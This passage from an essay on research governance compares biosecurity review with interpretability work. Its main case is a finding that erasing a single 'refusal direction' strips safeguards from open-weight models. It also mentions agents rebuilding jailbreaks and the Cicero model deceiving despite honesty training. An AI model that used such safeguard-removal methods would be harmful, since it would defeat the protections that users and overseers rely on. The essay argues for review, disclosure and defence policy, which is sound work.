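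The plan covers only new data, and it depends on an assumption that may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues think measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous in a training set than its genetic sequence alone, but they point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. They therefore call their levels hypotheses to test. Anyone who ranks interpretability findings by danger will have the same problem, because hardly anyone has measured how much a given finding adds to an attack.

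### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

To misuse a paper about a dangerous virus, a reader still needs the virus, a laboratory and considerable practical skill that isn't written down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes this skill as historically one of the main safeguards against misuse. Governments can also control the materials by registering laboratories or having DNA suppliers screen orders. A paper about a refusal direction can be put to use with just a computer and a freely downloaded model. Happe and colleagues draw the same contrast for hacking agents, noting that a biology laboratory is expensive to set up, while a ready-made language model costs very little to start using and almost nothing to pass on.

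Publication matters more in interpretability than in biology, because an attacker who has the paper and the model has nearly everything the attack requires. A mistaken decision to publish is also harder to correct, since no supplier or inspector can stop a reader from attempting the attack. Once somebody has made an altered model, other people can copy it without understanding how it works.

Other differences favour openness. The 2014 pause on flu research came mainly from the fear that a virus could escape by accident and spread by itself. A refusal direction does nothing until somebody uses it, so most containment rules have no counterpart in interpretability. The damage from one altered model is also limited by what that model can do, and models in 2024 could do far less damage than a pandemic. A company can fix a hosted model in days, much faster than anyone can develop and distribute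 a vaccine, but it can't fix old copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Apart from the rules on listed pathogens, American federal policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In interpretability this gap would be very large, because companies do much of the leading work and an individual can do a serious project on a small open-weight model without a grant. Conferences, employers and the websites that host models have more influence over these researchers than a funding agency does.

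AI agents widen the difference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agents that do research entirely on a computer from self-driving laboratories, which also need machines to run physical experiments. Most interpretability experiments are entirely computational, so an agent could repeat one from start to finish. Fang and colleagues' system rebuilt published jailbreaks in about half an hour each, while the American biosecurity board aims to review a proposal within 90 days.

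This advantage of biology may not last, since laboratories are becoming more automated too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that ethics boards may have to review many more proposals once AI systems write them. A committee that meets once a month would struggle to keep up in either field.

### The refusal finding under three kinds of rule

Biosecurity officials have tried defining risky research by lists of dangerous agents, by types of experiment and, since July 2026, by outcomes. Suppose interpretability had adopted one of these approaches in early 2024, before Arditi and colleagues published their finding on refusal.

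The equivalent of the 2012 policy's list of pathogens would be a list of models that people may study only after a review. It would probably have included the most capable models of the day, which were hosted. Arditi and colleagues used open-weight models, so they would not have needed a review. A longer list that included every popular open-weight model would have covered their work, but it would also have covered most academic interpretability, because those are the models that academics can look inside.

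A rule requiring review for certain types of experiment would follow the example of Gerald Fink's committee, which listed seven types, including making a vaccine ineffective. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is disabling a safeguard in a model that other people use. A plan to compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests might not have needed review, because it only involves observing the model. Erasing the direction found by that comparison clearly would have, so the team would have had to ask a committee before anyone knew whether the method worked.

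That is early enough to keep everything private, but the committee would have had little reason to, because attackers could already remove safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning. The rule would also have produced many referrals, since anyone who tests a defence has to try to break it. Most of the 80 papers on attacks and defences that Lent and colleagues examined might have needed a review.

A rule based on outcomes would resemble the 2026 policy and have two conditions. The work must produce a dangerous result, such as a way to remove safeguards, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The work by Arditi and colleagues met the first condition as soon as they measured how often the altered models complied. Whether it met the second is doubtful, because reviewers in 2024 could reasonably have said that the models were not very dangerous and that attackers had other methods.

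To reach a different answer, they would have had to predict how many people would use the technique. That depended partly on easy-to-use tools that other programmers built later.

| Kind of rule | Would it have caught the finding? | When, and who would have noticed | What reviewers could usefully have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | Probably not | Nobody, unless the list included ordinary open-weight models | Nothing |
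| Types of experiment | Yes, along with much harmless work | The researchers, before they erased the direction; then a committee | Everything, for as long as no other team found it |
| Outcomes | On the first condition; probably not on the second | The researchers, when they measured compliance; then a committee or board | The code and the permanent edit to the weights, for a short time |

Since other teams were close to the finding, even a review that caught it would probably have gained only months, or perhaps a year.

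The delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to develop a defence. The usual 60 to 90 days' notice to the models' developers would have been too short, because the first of the defences described earlier did not appear until 2025. A rule requiring a defence to be published with the attack, like the one at level 3 of Starace's scheme, could have held the paper back until another team published the same attack without a defence. Still, reviewers could have asked the developers to start work on a defence months earlier, which is probably the most that any of these rules could have achieved.

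### Review the plan, and again when something surprising happens

Biosecurity reviewers often changed research plans but stopped almost no finished papers. People who write about AI and biology also favour early review. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing the risks and the safer alternatives before research begins, and reviewing them until it ends.

Interpretability researchers can object to review before a project starts on the grounds that they often don't know what they will find. Starace and colleagues admit that their scheme would not have flagged Cicero, whose makers had tried to train it to be honest, at the start of the project. An interpretability experiment can also take just an afternoon, so reviewing each one beforehand would slow the field severely.

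The 2026 policy's duty to stop and report an unexpected danger suits such cases, and a laboratory that studies safety mechanisms could adopt a similar one. It would have its whole programme reviewed once a year and agree in advance to pause for another review if it got certain results, such as an edit that removes most of a model's refusals.

### Use reviewers who don't need the paper

Under most of the biosecurity rules, people who wanted the research to go ahead made the first judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a neutral body, made up of neither the scientists' opponents nor their funders, should enforce the rules.

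Independent reviewers are hard to find in a small field. The people who understand a new finding best are likely to be the team's friends or competitors, or to work for a company whose model is affected. A competitor who reviewed the finding would also learn of it early, which is a real drawback if the finding could make models more capable. A researcher without an employer has no review committee to consult.

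Slow reviewers can do harm as well. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. If another team is six months behind, a six-month delay amounts to a refusal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. A few conferences could share a review panel with these rules, open it to independent researchers, and keep anyone with a competing product off a case.

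### Write narrow criteria

After the trouble that vague wording caused in biosecurity, Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough that different institutions treat similar cases alike.

Computer security has had the same trouble. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. Critics said the wording would hinder ordinary work, such as telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the countries narrowed it after researchers and companies protested. Happe and colleagues conclude from this that any new export rule should define its targets narrowly, exempt research explicitly and have security researchers help draft it.

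Interpretability has an advantage here because researchers can measure many of the relevant effects. A criterion might cover any method that is cheaper or easier than every published one and makes a widely used open-weight model comply with more than half of a standard set of harmful requests. Two reviewers could usually agree on whether a finding meets that criterion.

A narrow rule misses whatever was not foreseen when it was written, as the American biosecurity list missed horsepox. It would also need frequent changes. The U.S. Government plans to review its biosecurity policy at least every four years, which would be too slow for interpretability. Yearly revision would help, as would a way to refer worrying cases that meet none of the written criteria. Such referrals bring back some of the vagueness that a narrow rule avoids, so they should lead only to a quick second opinion, not an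 automatic halt.

### Set up a way to share restricted findings

The plan to redact the bird-flu papers failed because there was no way to share the missing details with the people who needed them, so anyone who hopes to withhold part of a finding should set up a way to share it selectively beforehand.

Some AI researchers already share their work on restricted terms. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that work on biology, publishes two of its 107 tests as examples and keeps the full set under restricted access. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, the trusted research environment, in which approved researchers submit code to run where the data is held and receive only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. An interpretability group could do the same with a hosted model's activations or a list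 of sensitive features.

Sharing material through a secure environment works for large collections that outsiders cannot easily recreate, such as feature dictionaries and test sets, and for details of hosted models. It does much less to contain a finding that fits in one sentence. Once people know that a single direction controls refusal in an open-weight model, they can find the direction themselves, and a secure server cannot prevent that. Secure environments are also expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build one that small laboratories could use.

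### Publish the number of decisions

After two decades, nobody can tell whether biosecurity reviewers flagged so few projects because few were dangerous or because the reviewers missed the dangerous ones. Conferences that ask for dual-use assessments could more easily avoid this uncertainty by publishing how many assessments they received, how many went to a second reviewer, and how many papers changed as a result.

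Totals alone would not show what reviewers had missed, so a conference could also copy the new American board's power to audit statements that a project raises no concern. If 500 papers came with such a statement and five of the statements were wrong, organisers who checked a random quarter would have a 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, chance of finding at least one of the five. They would find only one or two on average, but even one would show that the totals were too low.

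In a small field, even the number of restricted papers can reveal too much. If a workshop with 30 papers announces that it restricted one about refusal, attackers know what to look for, and colleagues may be able to guess who wrote it. Organisers could avoid this by combining the figures for several conferences and publishing them a year late. Journal editors could have started doing this in 2003, which would have produced more than 20 years of figures to learn from.
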